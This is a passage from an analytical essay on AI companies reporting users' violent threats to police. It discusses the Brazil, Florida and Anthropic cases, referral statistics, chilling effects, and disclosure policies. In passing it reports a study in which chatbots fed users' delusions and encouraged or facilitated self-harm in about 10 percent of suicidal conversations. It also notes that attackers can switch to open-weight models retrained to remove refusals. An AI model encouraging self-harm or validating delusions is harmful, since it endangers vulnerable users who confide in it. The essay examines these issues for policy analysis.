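### A Brazilian farmer and half a conversation

The other OpenAI case concerns a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Rijo relays a news report, based on one by the BBC, that the farmer was accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies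 that he is guilty.

The lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The messages in the Florida case also lacked the replies. A reply can change what a message means. If the man who lost his job wrote "I'd wait for him by the side door," he might be answering ChatGPT's question about how the villain of his story gets his revenge. The replies might also show whether the assistant had calmed the user down or encouraged him.

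OpenAI may have had a legal or privacy reason for leaving out the replies, but it also has an interest in omitting them because people are suing it over what ChatGPT told violent users. A defendant could try to recover the replies from his own account if OpenAI has not closed it.

### A threat against Anthropic's chief executive

On a Friday afternoon in August, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned the account and called the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, which draws on reporting by The San Francisco Standard. The user told the newspaper that he had been joking. As of September 4, the police had not arrested or charged him.

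Common Dreams reports that Anthropic told the police this person "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic." That claim is hard to reconcile with a delay of almost four days. If he had meant it, he would have had the whole weekend to act. Either the reviewers did not read the message until after the weekend, or they read it sooner and did not think it was urgent. A spokesperson for Anthropic said the process had worked as intended.

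The American Prospect reports that Anthropic cited an internal policy and refused to show the police the messages, so they could not easily form their own opinion. Withholding the messages protects the user until a judge approves a warrant, but it also left the officers with only Anthropic's description of a threat against Anthropic.

Anthropic had good reason to be afraid. Within days, security guards in its lobby stopped a man who said an executive would be killed. The company's security staff also track what Anthropic calls persons of interest, so they may have known things about the user that were not in the chat. Even so, people who fear for their own lives are poorly placed to decide whether a stranger is joking. Anthropic could ask an outside reviewer to judge threats against its staff, as long as that did not add to the delay.

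### The woman who used Claude as a diary

At 5:10 on the morning of September 26, a 30-year-old woman in Florida told Claude that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office. About twenty hours later, she wrote that she had got a new gun and that this was the "last chance," according to Dellinger's *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (2026). An Anthropic employee judged the threat credible before the company reported her, according to Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026).

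Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and by September 30 she faced a felony charge that carries up to 15 years in prison. According to the sheriff, she said she used AI like a "diary." Constantin reports that the court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment for November 2. News outlets had reported no plea or verdict by early December.

Her explanation could matter in court. The Florida statute covers a threat sent in any manner that lets another person view it, so it would not cover a paper diary kept in a drawer. A prosecutor can argue that Anthropic's reviewers could view her messages. If that is right, the monitoring that caught the threat also helped make it a crime. The defense can cite *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show at least recklessness, meaning that the defendant knew others might well take the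 words as a threat of violence and went ahead anyway. A defendant who believed that nobody would read her messages has a decent argument that she was not reckless.

A conviction would not show whether Anthropic was right about the danger, because the charge is about what she wrote. A jury could convict her even if it was sure she would never have acted on it.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

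On October 30, OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or about two a day. If ChatGPT has a billion users, that is roughly one referral for every five million users. The company said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to news reports of two cases. One was the Brazilian farmer's. The other, a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, appears to be the Florida analyst's.

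The two referrals OpenAI used to illustrate its count both seem to predate the quarter it covers. The sheriff's office had the analyst's messages in May, and a man released on August 13 after 54 days must have been in custody by about June 20. The public therefore knows almost nothing about the 200 cases OpenAI counted.

Rijo points out that OpenAI doesn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, or how many led to an arrest or a charge. Bot Mutiny adds that nobody outside the company can check the number. OpenAI also doesn't say how often the police concluded there had been no danger, which would matter most to anyone worried about errors.

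Without a figure for an earlier period, it is also impossible to tell how much the looser criteria OpenAI adopted after Tumbler Ridge changed how often it reports users. Referrals have grown tenfold if the company made 20 in the third quarter of 2025, but only slightly if it made 180.

OpenAI already publishes this kind of detail about requests from the police. According to its report on government requests, in the second half of 2025 it received 75 demands for the content of users' conversations and handed over data in 62 of those cases. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. Some of the other nine may have been defective or about people with no account. Still, OpenAI turned down nine emergency requests in those six months, and by the following summer it was making more than 200 reports of its own in three months. It could easily produce a similar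 table for referrals, except that it would have to ask the police what became of each one.

The first of the promised Community Safety Reports may fill some of these gaps. OpenAI says it will cover July to December 2026, explain how the company detects and investigates violence, and include anonymized examples and "relevant data." Unless OpenAI adds older figures, the report will leave out the months just after Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI will also choose the examples, and a company is unlikely to include a case in which the police visited someone who posed no threat.

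It is even less clear how many users Anthropic reports. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) links to a Tom's Hardware article that counts the woman's conversation as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August. The American Prospect describes Anthropic's reports to police departments as routine. If that is right, the known cases are a small part of the total.

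A count of referrals also leaves out people whom a company should have reported but didn't. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by a woman who says OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for activity related to mass-casualty weapons. According to the complaint, a human team reviewed the account the next day, including a chat titled "Violence list expansion," and restored it. The user was later charged with four felonies, including communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. If these allegations are true, the human team was wrong to overrule the automated system.

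### Whether the reports prevented violence

An arrest doesn't prove that a company's report prevented an attack, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the report. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, keeps a database of AI incidents with machine-written summaries. One entry, *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil*, credits the report with preventing potential harm. Another, *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida*, makes the slightly weaker claim that the report plausibly prevented harm. Neither entry includes evidence of what the two men would have done if they hadn't been reported.

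The published figures are compatible with very different estimates of how many killings referrals prevent. At the current rate, OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year. If one in 100 of those users would otherwise have killed someone, and police action stops half of them, referrals would prevent four killings a year. If only one in 10,000 would have killed someone, referrals would prevent one killing every 25 years.

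What the police found can help narrow this range. A recently bought gun or a map of the manager's route home is evidence that a user had gone beyond talking. The evidence in the Florida analyst's case is mixed. He apparently had no guns, which makes the murder plan less credible, but he was stalking the woman. The referral very likely helped end months of harassment, which is a substantial benefit whether or not he would have killed her.

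A better test would compare people whom OpenAI reported with similar people whom it didn't. Choosing at random which dangerous users to report would be unethical, but OpenAI already has a comparison group. Before it loosened its criteria for reporting, it banned some accounts for violence without telling the police, though it would report them today. The Tumbler Ridge account was one of them. If researchers could learn, under strict confidentiality, how many others there were and how many of their owners went on to attack someone, they would have a rough idea of what happens when nobody calls the police. One attacker among 50 such accounts would be a much stronger argument for reporting than one among 5,000.

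Even then, the comparison would take years because attacks are so rare. A study would need about 4,700 people in each group to distinguish a 1 percent rate of attacks from a 0.5 percent rate with the confidence researchers usually require. That is almost six years of referrals at the present rate. Police could report simpler things sooner, such as whether they found a weapon, whether the likely victim was already afraid, and whether they learned anything new.

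### What a doubtful report costs

The farmer spent 54 days in custody and is still barred from going near his son. This was a small harm if he was planning to kill the boy, but a serious one if he was describing terrible thoughts to an AI assistant and would never have acted on them. A later acquittal would not undo the time he spent in custody.

Reported users can suffer other harms before any court has ruled. News sites published the Florida woman's full name within a week of her arrest, and those pages will still come up in searches even if a jury clears her. The analyst who lost his job turned out to be guilty, but an innocent man could lose his in the same way, because employers don't have to wait for a verdict. The San Francisco user was never charged, but he lost his account and had to explain a joke to a reporter.

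The worst outcome is that the police hurt somebody. The deputies who went to the Florida woman's home had reason to believe she had a new gun and wanted to shoot deputies. That arrest went well, but officers who expect an armed attacker can misread a sudden movement. In Wichita, Kansas, in 2017, a hoax caller reported a shooting and hostages at a house, and an officer killed the unarmed man who came to the door. Reviewers who have read a real conversation are much less likely than a hoax caller to send the police to the wrong person, but they can still send officers to someone who is drunk, frightened or psychotic and has falsely claimed to own a rifle.

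If one police visit in 10,000 ended in a death (an invented figure), 800 referrals a year would cause about one death every 12 years. Reporting would still save many lives if it prevented four killings a year, but it would cause more deaths than it prevented if it stopped only one killing every 25 years. The case for reporting therefore depends on how many killings it prevents, which nobody has measured, and on what the police do first. In Palm Beach County, they first visited the woman the analyst had threatened, which put nobody at risk and gave them better evidence than the chats.

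### Whether the police can handle more reports

Two referrals a day, spread over many countries, are not a great burden. The reporting of child sexual abuse material gives an idea of what happens at a larger scale. OpenAI alone sent the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children about 700 reports a day in the first half of 2026, more than 300 times its rate of referrals for violence.

The center received 36.2 million reports from all sources in 2023. It marked about 64,000 of them, fewer than one in 500, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. In *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford found that American police could not keep up and had trouble deciding which reports to investigate first. Two reports might each describe a man who had uploaded a single image, and if only one of the men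 was also abusing a child, an officer could not tell from the reports which one.

Reports of threats would be at least as hard to rank, and police would have less time to do it. An officer with 50 angry messages to read can't leave them until next month if one of the writers means to act tomorrow. The number of officers may be a smaller problem. If companies sent American police 100,000 threats a year and each took ten hours, the work would occupy fewer than 600 full-time officers, and the country has several hundred thousand. But the reports would be spread unevenly, and a sheriff with four deputies might get one on a night when all four were busy.

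Child abuse reports at least go to one center, in a fairly standard form. According to OpenAI's child safety report for the first half of 2025, they may include the illegal content and information about the user and the victim, and the center reviews them first. The San Francisco police got no messages, and the investigators in Florida and Brazil apparently got only half of each conversation. A common format that included the replies and the time of each message would help an officer more than a larger number of reports would.

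OpenAI's count of child abuse reports includes follow-ups and repeat reports about the same user. Unless OpenAI counts referrals for threats differently, "over 200 referrals" could involve noticeably fewer than 200 people.

The number of reports may rise whatever thresholds companies set. In OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint*, Michelle DeLaune, who runs the center, warns that generative AI is "lowering barriers, increasing scale" in child exploitation. On November 16, OpenAI announced support for police who investigate these crimes. It could offer the same support to the officers and threat-assessment teams that receive its reports of violence.

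In OpenAI's two known cases, the FBI sorted and forwarded the reports, and this step can fail too. In January 2018 a caller told the FBI's tip line that a young man in Florida had guns, wanted to kill people and might attack a school. The FBI never passed the tip to its Miami office, and about five weeks later he killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland. A company that reports a user can't be sure that anyone will act, and often can't find out whether anyone did. If the police had to tell the company what they did with each referral, its staff could learn which of their judgments had been right and call again about referrals that nobody had read.

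## Whether the prospect of being reported makes people hold back

People whom no company has reported also hear about arrests. If the man who lost his job had read about the Florida woman and her "diary," he might have closed the chat without mentioning his manager. OpenAI's reviewers would then have had nothing to read, and the assistant could not have asked him what he meant.

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or help-seeking because they fear being watched or reported. Defenders of the refuse-only view argue similarly that a man who expects to be reported will keep his plan to himself. Companies never see the messages people decide not to send, so counts of flags, bans and referrals can't reveal the effect.

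### Who might hold back

Most of the people who might hold back have lawful but sensitive questions. A novelist may want to know how quickly a poison works, or a student may be writing an essay about nerve agents. Neither would have hurt anyone, so keeping them from asking makes nobody safer. Each person who holds back loses little, since they can often find the answer in a library, but there could be tens of millions of such people.

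Holding back is riskier for people in distress. Someone who is thinking about suicide, or who is frightened by their own anger, may tell an assistant what they would tell nobody else, and a good reply might persuade them to see a doctor. If fear of being reported keeps them quiet, a rule meant to prevent deaths could cause some.

A reporting rule is supposed to scare people who are planning harm into giving up. But someone may instead move his planning to paper, or to a downloaded model that runs on his own computer, where no classifier scores what he types. The police then lose a possible tip, and if he downloads a model, he may gain an assistant that refuses less.

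A rough calculation, in which all the figures are invented, shows how much the effect of reporting depends on whether people in distress keep talking. Under one earlier assumption, OpenAI's referrals would prevent four killings a year. Suppose that 200,000 people a year would tell ChatGPT about serious violent thoughts, that fear of being reported silences 5 percent of them, and that talking would have stopped one in 2,000 of those silenced from killing somebody. Reporting would then cause five killings a year, one more than it prevents. If fear silenced only 1 percent, reporting would cause one killing a year. Researchers have tried to measure how many people fall silent in other settings.

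### Wikipedia and Google after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency. They revealed PRISM, a program that gave the agency access to data from large internet companies. Millions of people learned within days that the government might be watching what they did online, so researchers could compare their behavior before and after the news.

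In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney counted visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, chosen from a list of terrorism-related terms that the Department of Homeland Security looks for on social media. The articles drew 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views fell by about 19 percent after the disclosures, but a simple average can't separate a sudden drop from a decline that was already under way. Penney therefore fitted this equation to the monthly totals:

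*Y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*t* + *b*₂*D* + *b*₃*P* + error.

*Y* is the number of views in a month, and *t* counts the months from the start of the data. *D* is 0 before the disclosures and 1 after them, so *b*₂ measures the sudden jump or drop. *P* counts the months since the disclosures, so *b*₃ measures any change in the trend.

The sudden drop was more than 30 percent of the previous month's views. But the article on Hamas distorted the trend, because it drew enormous numbers of readers in two months when Israel was fighting in Gaza. Without that article, the drop was just under 25 percent, and views went from rising by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000. English Wikipedia as a whole lost 15 percent of its views at the same time. If 15 percentage points of the drop had nothing to do with terrorism, about 10 remain.

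*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers*, a 2017 review in The Signpost, a newspaper about Wikipedia, praises Penney's care but points out that the study counts only visits from desktop computers. Readers were moving to phones, which could explain much of the long decline without fear of the government. That shift is a poor explanation for the sudden drop in June, but many American students go on vacation that month, and the study's equation doesn't account for the season. Overall, the evidence is fairly good for an immediate effect but weak for a lasting one.

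*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) used Google's public data on 282 search terms in eleven countries. Marthews and Tucker had people rate how sensitive each term was, for instance whether it might get the searcher into trouble with the government or embarrass them in front of a friend. Penney reports their main result as a 5 percent fall in searches for privacy-sensitive terms. Another version of the paper reports a fall of roughly 10 percent for the terms raters thought most likely to cause trouble with the government.

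StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) described a small but definite change in Americans' searches, and called some press reports that they had stopped searching for forbidden words a wild exaggeration. According to Priceonomics, Americans did not cut back on personally sensitive searches such as "gender reassignment," although people in other countries did. Google's data show only relative search volume, and Marthews and Tucker could not tell whether people had given up a search or switched to another search engine for it.

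Neither study identifies who stopped reading or searching. Almost all of them were probably harmless, because terrorists are so rare, but web traffic data can't confirm this. The effect on people's use of AI assistants could be larger, because typing "I want to kill my manager" reveals far more than opening an article about dirty bombs. But it could also be smaller, because PRISM involved secret government surveillance on a huge scale, while OpenAI refers only a tiny share of its users to the police.

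### Homicides after duty-to-warn laws

A more alarming estimate comes from a study of laws that require therapists to warn a patient's likely victim. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards 2014) estimates the laws' effect on homicide, using the fact that US states adopted them in different years and in different forms. Its fixed-effects model compares changes in the homicide rate in states that adopted a law with changes over the same years in states that did not, so permanent differences in how violent the states are do not affect the estimate.

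Edwards found that mandatory laws raised the homicide rate by 0.4, or 5 percent. Homicide rates are normally given per 100,000 people, so a state of ten million would have about 40 more killings a year. Edwards suggests that patients may forgo treatment that would have prevented violence.

Therapists may be avoiding patients as well. According to the abstract of a 2010 draft, which Behar (2010) reposted in *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*, the laws give therapists a reason not to see the most dangerous patients. (The published estimate is lower than the one in Behar's title.) If therapists are responsible for the increase in homicides, we can learn little from it about whether users would hold back. But an AI company could react the same way, ending every chat about violence to avoid having to judge whether the threat was real. The fired man would then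 lose the conversation even though he was willing to talk.

The size of the estimate is hard to believe. If people whom therapy could have reached committed 5 percent of homicides before the laws, the laws would have had to double that group's killings to raise the total by 5 percent. Many states also adopted their laws in the 1980s and early 1990s, when crack cocaine drove up homicide much more in some places than in others. If the laws and crack arrived in the same states at the same time, a fixed-effects model can't fully separate their effects. Edwards reports that the result held up under changes to the model and under falsification tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. Even so, other researchers would need to find the same result with different data before a legislature could rely on the figure.

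If the true effect were a tenth as large, it would still mean four more killings a year in that state of ten million. Supporters of a duty to report would have to show that the warnings prevented at least as many.

### Abuse survivors who did not ask for help

Many US states require doctors, teachers and others to report certain kinds of abuse, and about a third of states require every adult to report suspected child abuse. In 2015, a domestic violence hotline surveyed people waiting to chat online with one of its advocates. Of 2,462 adult survivors, 35 percent said they had at some point not asked someone for help because they feared that person would have to report the abuse. Among survivors under 18, the figure was 48 percent, according to Youth Today's *Domestic violence survivors say mandatory reporting laws made their lives worse* (2017).

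In the survey, 341 of the adults had also been warned that the person they were talking to would have to report what they said, and 61 percent of these said the warning had changed what they shared. About a third of that 61 percent left things out or misdescribed them. One woman, for example, left out the violence itself. More than a fifth stopped seeking help, either from the person who warned them or from anyone. Only 2.5 percent used the warning to get a report made.

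*Mandatory Reporting of Domestic Violence* describes a survey of 388 women who had used shelters in Kentucky. Almost two in five said they would have been less likely to contact a shelter if they had known it would report their case. Yet few opposed mandatory reporting outright, so a person can approve of a reporting rule and still avoid the people who have to follow it.

Both surveys leave out survivors who never asked anyone for help, who may be the people most frightened by reporting laws. The surveys also rely on people's memories or their guesses about what they would do. About 40 percent of those invited to the hotline survey took part, and people who had a bad experience with reporting may have been more likely to respond.

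The fears also differ. A survivor may fear that her partner will take revenge or that officials will take her children, while the fired man would fear for himself, because the report would be about his own words. His case is closer to that of a patient telling a therapist about a violent urge, so the size of these effects may not predict his behavior well.

One finding from the hotline probably does apply to AI assistants. When survivors explained whom they had been afraid to tell, almost 29 percent named a relative or friend. Most states don't require ordinary adults to report, so people evidently fear reports that the law doesn't require. Similarly, a ChatGPT user who has seen a headline about an arrest may believe that any dark remark will be reported to the police, whatever OpenAI's criteria are.

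### Evidence from AI assistants

There is little direct evidence on assistants. Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing what users typed after learning that the company might report them with what other users typed without being told.

The closest study is Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*. They analyzed Reddit posts about using AI while in distress, then surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had turned to AI for emotional support. Most were already getting professional care, and the most common reason they gave for using AI was not wanting to burden other people. The more serious their condition, the less they wanted the AI to escalate a crisis.

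If this pattern is general, the people a company most wants to protect are the least happy for it to call for help. Even measures milder than a police report could deter them. A man who confides in ChatGPT to avoid worrying his sister, for example, could be put off by a feature that might alert her. But the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues measured preferences, and someone can dislike a rule without changing what they type. It also included only people who had already used AI for support, so it missed anyone who stays away out of fear.

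*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) describes an experiment on chatbot memory. Participants talked to a chatbot in two sessions over two days. For some, it introduced itself as a stranger that would forget the conversation, and for others as a companion that would remember it. One session asked about loneliness and lost relationships, the other about hobbies and favorite films. When the personal questions came first, people felt more comfortable opening up to the stranger than to the companion. When the hobbies came first, the difference in comfort was not significant.

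This suggests that a sentence or two at the start of a chat can affect how safe people feel, and that a little friendly conversation can weaken the effect. It does not show how people would react to a warning about the police, because the thought of a conversation being forgotten is much less alarming than the thought of it being reported, and how comfortable people feel is different from how much they disclose.

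People tell assistants things they could keep to themselves. DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) reports that a third of all users, and 56 percent of AI enthusiasts, tell chatbots things they keep from other people. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it benefits if people worry about this, but the findings fit what Altman has said about how people use ChatGPT.

How much people lose by not confiding in an assistant depends on how good its replies would have been. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which chatbots had fed users' delusions. After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm in 56.4 percent of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9 percent. These conversations are not typical, and newer models may do better. Still, a person who stops confiding in an assistant sometimes avoids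 bad advice.

Figures on overall use show no decline in the use of assistants, but they are poorly suited to detecting a chilling effect. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49 percent of US adults used chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, but it asked the question in February 2026, too early for the arrests to have had any effect. Toronto Metropolitan University surveyed 1,700 Canadians in April, two months after Tumbler Ridge, and found that nearly half used AI tools at least weekly, but a single survey can't show a change. Even a rise in use could hide a chilling effect, because a person who has stopped confiding in ChatGPT may use it more for other tasks, such as spreadsheets.

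Researchers could learn much more from the companies' own data. OpenAI already estimates the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If it published that share for every week of 2026, researchers could fit Penney's equation to it and look for a drop after Tumbler Ridge, or after early October, when Wilkins and others reported the Florida woman's arrest. They would have to allow for changes in OpenAI's models and classifiers, which could also affect it.

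For now, predictions rest on argument. The Epoch Times predicts that Bill C-34 will discourage Canadians from discussing history, extremist ideas and mental illness with chatbots, because companies would have to scrutinize lawful conversations to find the forbidden ones. That is plausible, but its article contains no data.

### What the public wants companies to report

Polls taken in Canada after Tumbler Ridge found broad support for reporting. In March 2026, the Angus Reid Institute asked 4,005 Canadians whether the law should require companies like OpenAI to report users who discuss illegal or potentially illegal topics (*Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents*, 2026). Thirty-two percent said yes, even for potentially illegal activity, and 45 percent said yes, but only for illegal activity. Nine percent said no, and the rest were unsure.

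The question is a poor measure of opinion about threats. Discussing an illegal topic is usually legal, so it's unclear what the 45 percent had in mind. Some may have been thinking of a murder plan and others of someone asking how to evade taxes.

Only 17 percent of men under 35 supported the broadest duty, compared with 46 percent of women aged 55 and over. In the Toronto survey, Canadians under 45 used AI tools more than older Canadians did. Support for reporting is therefore weaker in the age groups whose conversations companies would read most.

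El Shennawy (2026), in *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report suspected violence*, reports a survey with a clearer question. Seventy-seven percent of the respondents, all subscribers to the Canadian business publication The Logic, wanted the government to require chatbot companies to report suspected imminent violence. Ten percent were opposed. Fewer than 1 percent greatly trusted technology and social media companies to protect their data. Readers who choose to answer a business publication's survey don't represent the country, but many of these respondents want companies they don't greatly trust to judge which conversations the police should see, perhaps because they imagine the companies reading other people's conversations and not their own.

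Public support for a duty to report is a reason for a democracy to consider one. But as the Kentucky women showed, that support is weak evidence about whether the duty would make people hold back.

### Reasons to doubt that the effect is large

Sceptics can point out that people often say they are worried and then carry on as before. Lavigne, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots*, found that 79 percent of Canadians were concerned about chatbots violating their privacy. Two months after the report's release, nearly half of Canadians were using AI tools every week. Some of the worried people may avoid these tools, but the two shares add up to more than 100 percent, so others must be using them.

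Similarly, after the Snowden disclosures, almost nine in ten American adults had heard about the surveillance, but only about a third of those said they had changed their phone or internet habits, and 13 percent said they avoided certain terms online. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* discusses a survey of Muslim Americans, who had more reason than most to think the government was watching them. Yet 77.2 percent knew of no fellow Muslim whose online habits had changed because of possible surveillance. However, people who fear surveillance may not admit it to a stranger on the telephone, so the survey may understate the effect.

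Effects that do appear may fade. Penney describes a study by Sören Preibusch of Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identities. People behaved differently right after the disclosures, but the change "faded quickly." Penney also cites an experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert in which the risk of embarrassing exposure online had little effect on people's behavior. Participants partly chose their own exposure, so those who cared most about privacy may have avoided the risk.

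Many users may not notice the news. In *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, a note published by Wittes (2014), Tucker similarly expected the Snowden disclosures not to affect searches because few people might be interested in them. The Florida woman allegedly typed her threats to Claude several weeks after newspapers had reported that Anthropic had called the police about another user, so either she had not heard about it or it did not stop her.

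Finally, people sometimes hold back from messages that would have hurt someone. If the fired man decides not to ask ChatGPT to word a threatening letter because he is afraid of being reported, his manager is better off. A study that counted every unsent message as a harm would misclassify this benefit of the rule.

These arguments suggest that people are unlikely to abandon assistants in large numbers. They are less reassuring about people in distress, who are few enough that a national survey could miss a change in their behavior. If everyone with violent thoughts stopped talking to ChatGPT, its total number of users might barely change.

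### Moving to models that nobody watches

Anyone with a reasonably powerful computer can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, and run it offline. No company can then read the conversation or ban the user, so a patient who wants to discuss a frightening thought can keep talking without fear of a report. Someone planning an attack can also escape a reviewer's notice this way, and can avoid refusals by using a version retrained to remove them.

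Monitoring might therefore catch careless planners and miss careful ones, who are presumably more dangerous. This is a serious objection to relying on reports, but how serious depends on how many planners would take precautions.

The known cases suggest that some people would not hold back. The Tumbler Ridge attacker went back to ChatGPT after a ban had shown that OpenAI was watching, and the Florida analyst confided in it for two months. People who are angry or unwell often don't plan carefully, and many who confide in an assistant may not consider that others can read what they write.

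But these are the cases that would come to light. If a planner had moved to a private model before typing anything alarming, OpenAI would have had nothing to report, and journalists would probably never have heard about the conversation. The known cases show that some dangerous people stay on monitored services, but not what share of them do.

Reporting could also become less effective as it becomes better known. In its first year, most users won't have heard of it. After a dozen well-publicized trials, every would-be attacker may know to avoid ChatGPT, and frightened patients who have heard the same stories will avoid it too. The company would then find fewer real attack plans each year and keep losing people it could have helped.

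### An experiment that would measure the effect

Researchers could recruit several thousand adults who had recently felt furious with someone, desperately lonely or suicidal, and invite each to talk to an assistant about it. People in immediate danger would go straight to a clinician instead. The assistant would open every conversation with a short notice, chosen at random:

- **Comparison:** The assistant can make mistakes.
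- **Review:** Staff may read conversations that automated systems flag.
- **Reporting:** Staff may read flagged conversations and tell the police about serious threats.
- **Reporting with numbers:** The same notice, with the share of users the company actually reports.

All four notices would have to be true of the service, and everyone would have access to the same full policy, so the groups would differ only in which notice the assistant showed them. Accurate notices matter for trust as well as ethics. Cox and colleagues told some participants that the chatbot would not remember them, but stored everyone's messages for technical purposes and word counts. If a study of fear of monitoring did the same, it would confirm that fear.

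The assistant would then ask everyone the same open questions, such as what had been hardest that week. Raters who did not know which notice each person had seen would score how much that person revealed about violence, suicide and other sensitive subjects. Comparing the review and reporting groups would separate dislike of being read from fear of the police. The group that saw the numbers would show whether people reveal more once they know how rare reports are.

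A week later, the researchers would ask participants whether they had talked to a friend or a doctor and whether they had started using a private model. If people who held back from the assistant had confided in a doctor instead, holding back would have done them little harm.

The study would need to be large. If 20 percent of the comparison group disclosed a violent or suicidal thought, each group would need about 900 people to detect a fall to 15 percent, and about 6,000 to detect a fall to 18 percent. These figures are based on the usual standards of an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

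Volunteers know that researchers are studying them, so they may be guarded whatever notice they see. OpenAI or Anthropic could avoid this by varying the notice among ordinary users and publishing only totals. To detect a fall from 0.15 to 0.14 percent in the weekly share of users who show signs of suicidal planning, OpenAI would need about 2.3 million users in each group, a tiny fraction of its users. An independent board should be able to stop the trial early, because a notice that deters suicidal users from speaking openly could lead to deaths during the study.

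Even a trial of that size could not measure what people planning to kill somebody do, because if they are one user in a million, each group would contain only about two of them. Evidence about them would have to come from police records, made after attacks, of which AI tools the attacker had used and whether they had left a monitored service for a private one.

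## What users should be told, and when

The notices in that experiment would appear at the top of the chat, where participants could hardly miss them. Real services are less direct. A company can tell users about monitoring and reports at four points: in the terms before they start, when a conversation is close to warranting action, when the company acts, and afterward. Telling them is much more dangerous at some of these points than at others. Learning in January that OpenAI's staff may report threats wouldn't make the man who lost his job any more dangerous to his manager, but if he learns at midnight that they have just reported his threat, he may act on it right away instead of waiting until six o'clock the next day.

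### Before the first message

People can't consent to a rule they have never heard of. Someone who knows that staff may read a flagged chat can decide what to type, and may tell a doctor about a frightening thought instead. Publishing the rule also lets outsiders criticize it, which is the purpose of the disclosure requirements in Canada's Bill C-34.

The argument against publishing a reporting rule is that it teaches people how to avoid being reported. If OpenAI announced that it reports anyone who names a target, a weapon and a date, someone planning an attack could leave out the date. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which companies publish the facts that decide a referral, such as target, means and timing, but not how the detection system works. A careful planner could still withhold those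 facts, though an assistant can't do much about a plan that its user doesn't mention.

In October 2026, they collected 27 public documents from six US companies and compared the documents with seven of their own eight conditions for a justified referral. The eighth doesn't apply to companies because it concerns how the state uses the chats. The table lists the grounds they found for sharing a user's information without a request, and how much each company explains in advance.

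| Company | Grounds for sharing | What users can learn in advance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible harm to others; elsewhere, also rights and property | The steps from detection to referral, and a general threshold |
| Meta | Emergencies, but also fraud, rights and property | The situations, and that detection can lead to contact with the police |
| Microsoft | Danger of death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | The situations |
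| Anthropic | Serious harm to a person or to property | The situations |
| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | The purposes |
| xAI | Personal safety, rights and property | The purposes |

Google and xAI have only general provisions on sharing data, which don't mention the police. OpenAI explains the most, but its documents are inconsistent. A user who reads its April safety post would conclude that it reports only people who may be about to hurt somebody. Its US privacy policy, updated on September 10, also allows it to share data with governments to protect its own rights or property. OpenAI doesn't state which document takes precedence. Anthropic's consumer terms let it report users to the police "at our sole discretion," so even a user who read them in full wouldn't know what would lead to a report.

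Three of the researchers judged each company separately and agreed on 41 of 48 judgments. Most of the disagreements concerned how serious the harm had to be, how much information the company hands over and how much it discloses in advance. The study covers only the companies' documents, so a company could be more careful in practice than its terms require. But these companies can write precisely. Meta, for example, tells families that it will alert the parent if a teenager's intent in a conversation about self-harm is ambiguous. Cheon and colleagues see no reason why a company could not describe its referrals to the police as precisely.

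A better document would not help users much if they didn't open it. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked people shopping for software online and found that one or two in 1,000 opened the license agreement. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2020) asked 543 students to join an invented social network. Under its terms, the network could share their data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and students agreed to give up their first-born child as payment. Ninety-eight percent missed these clauses.

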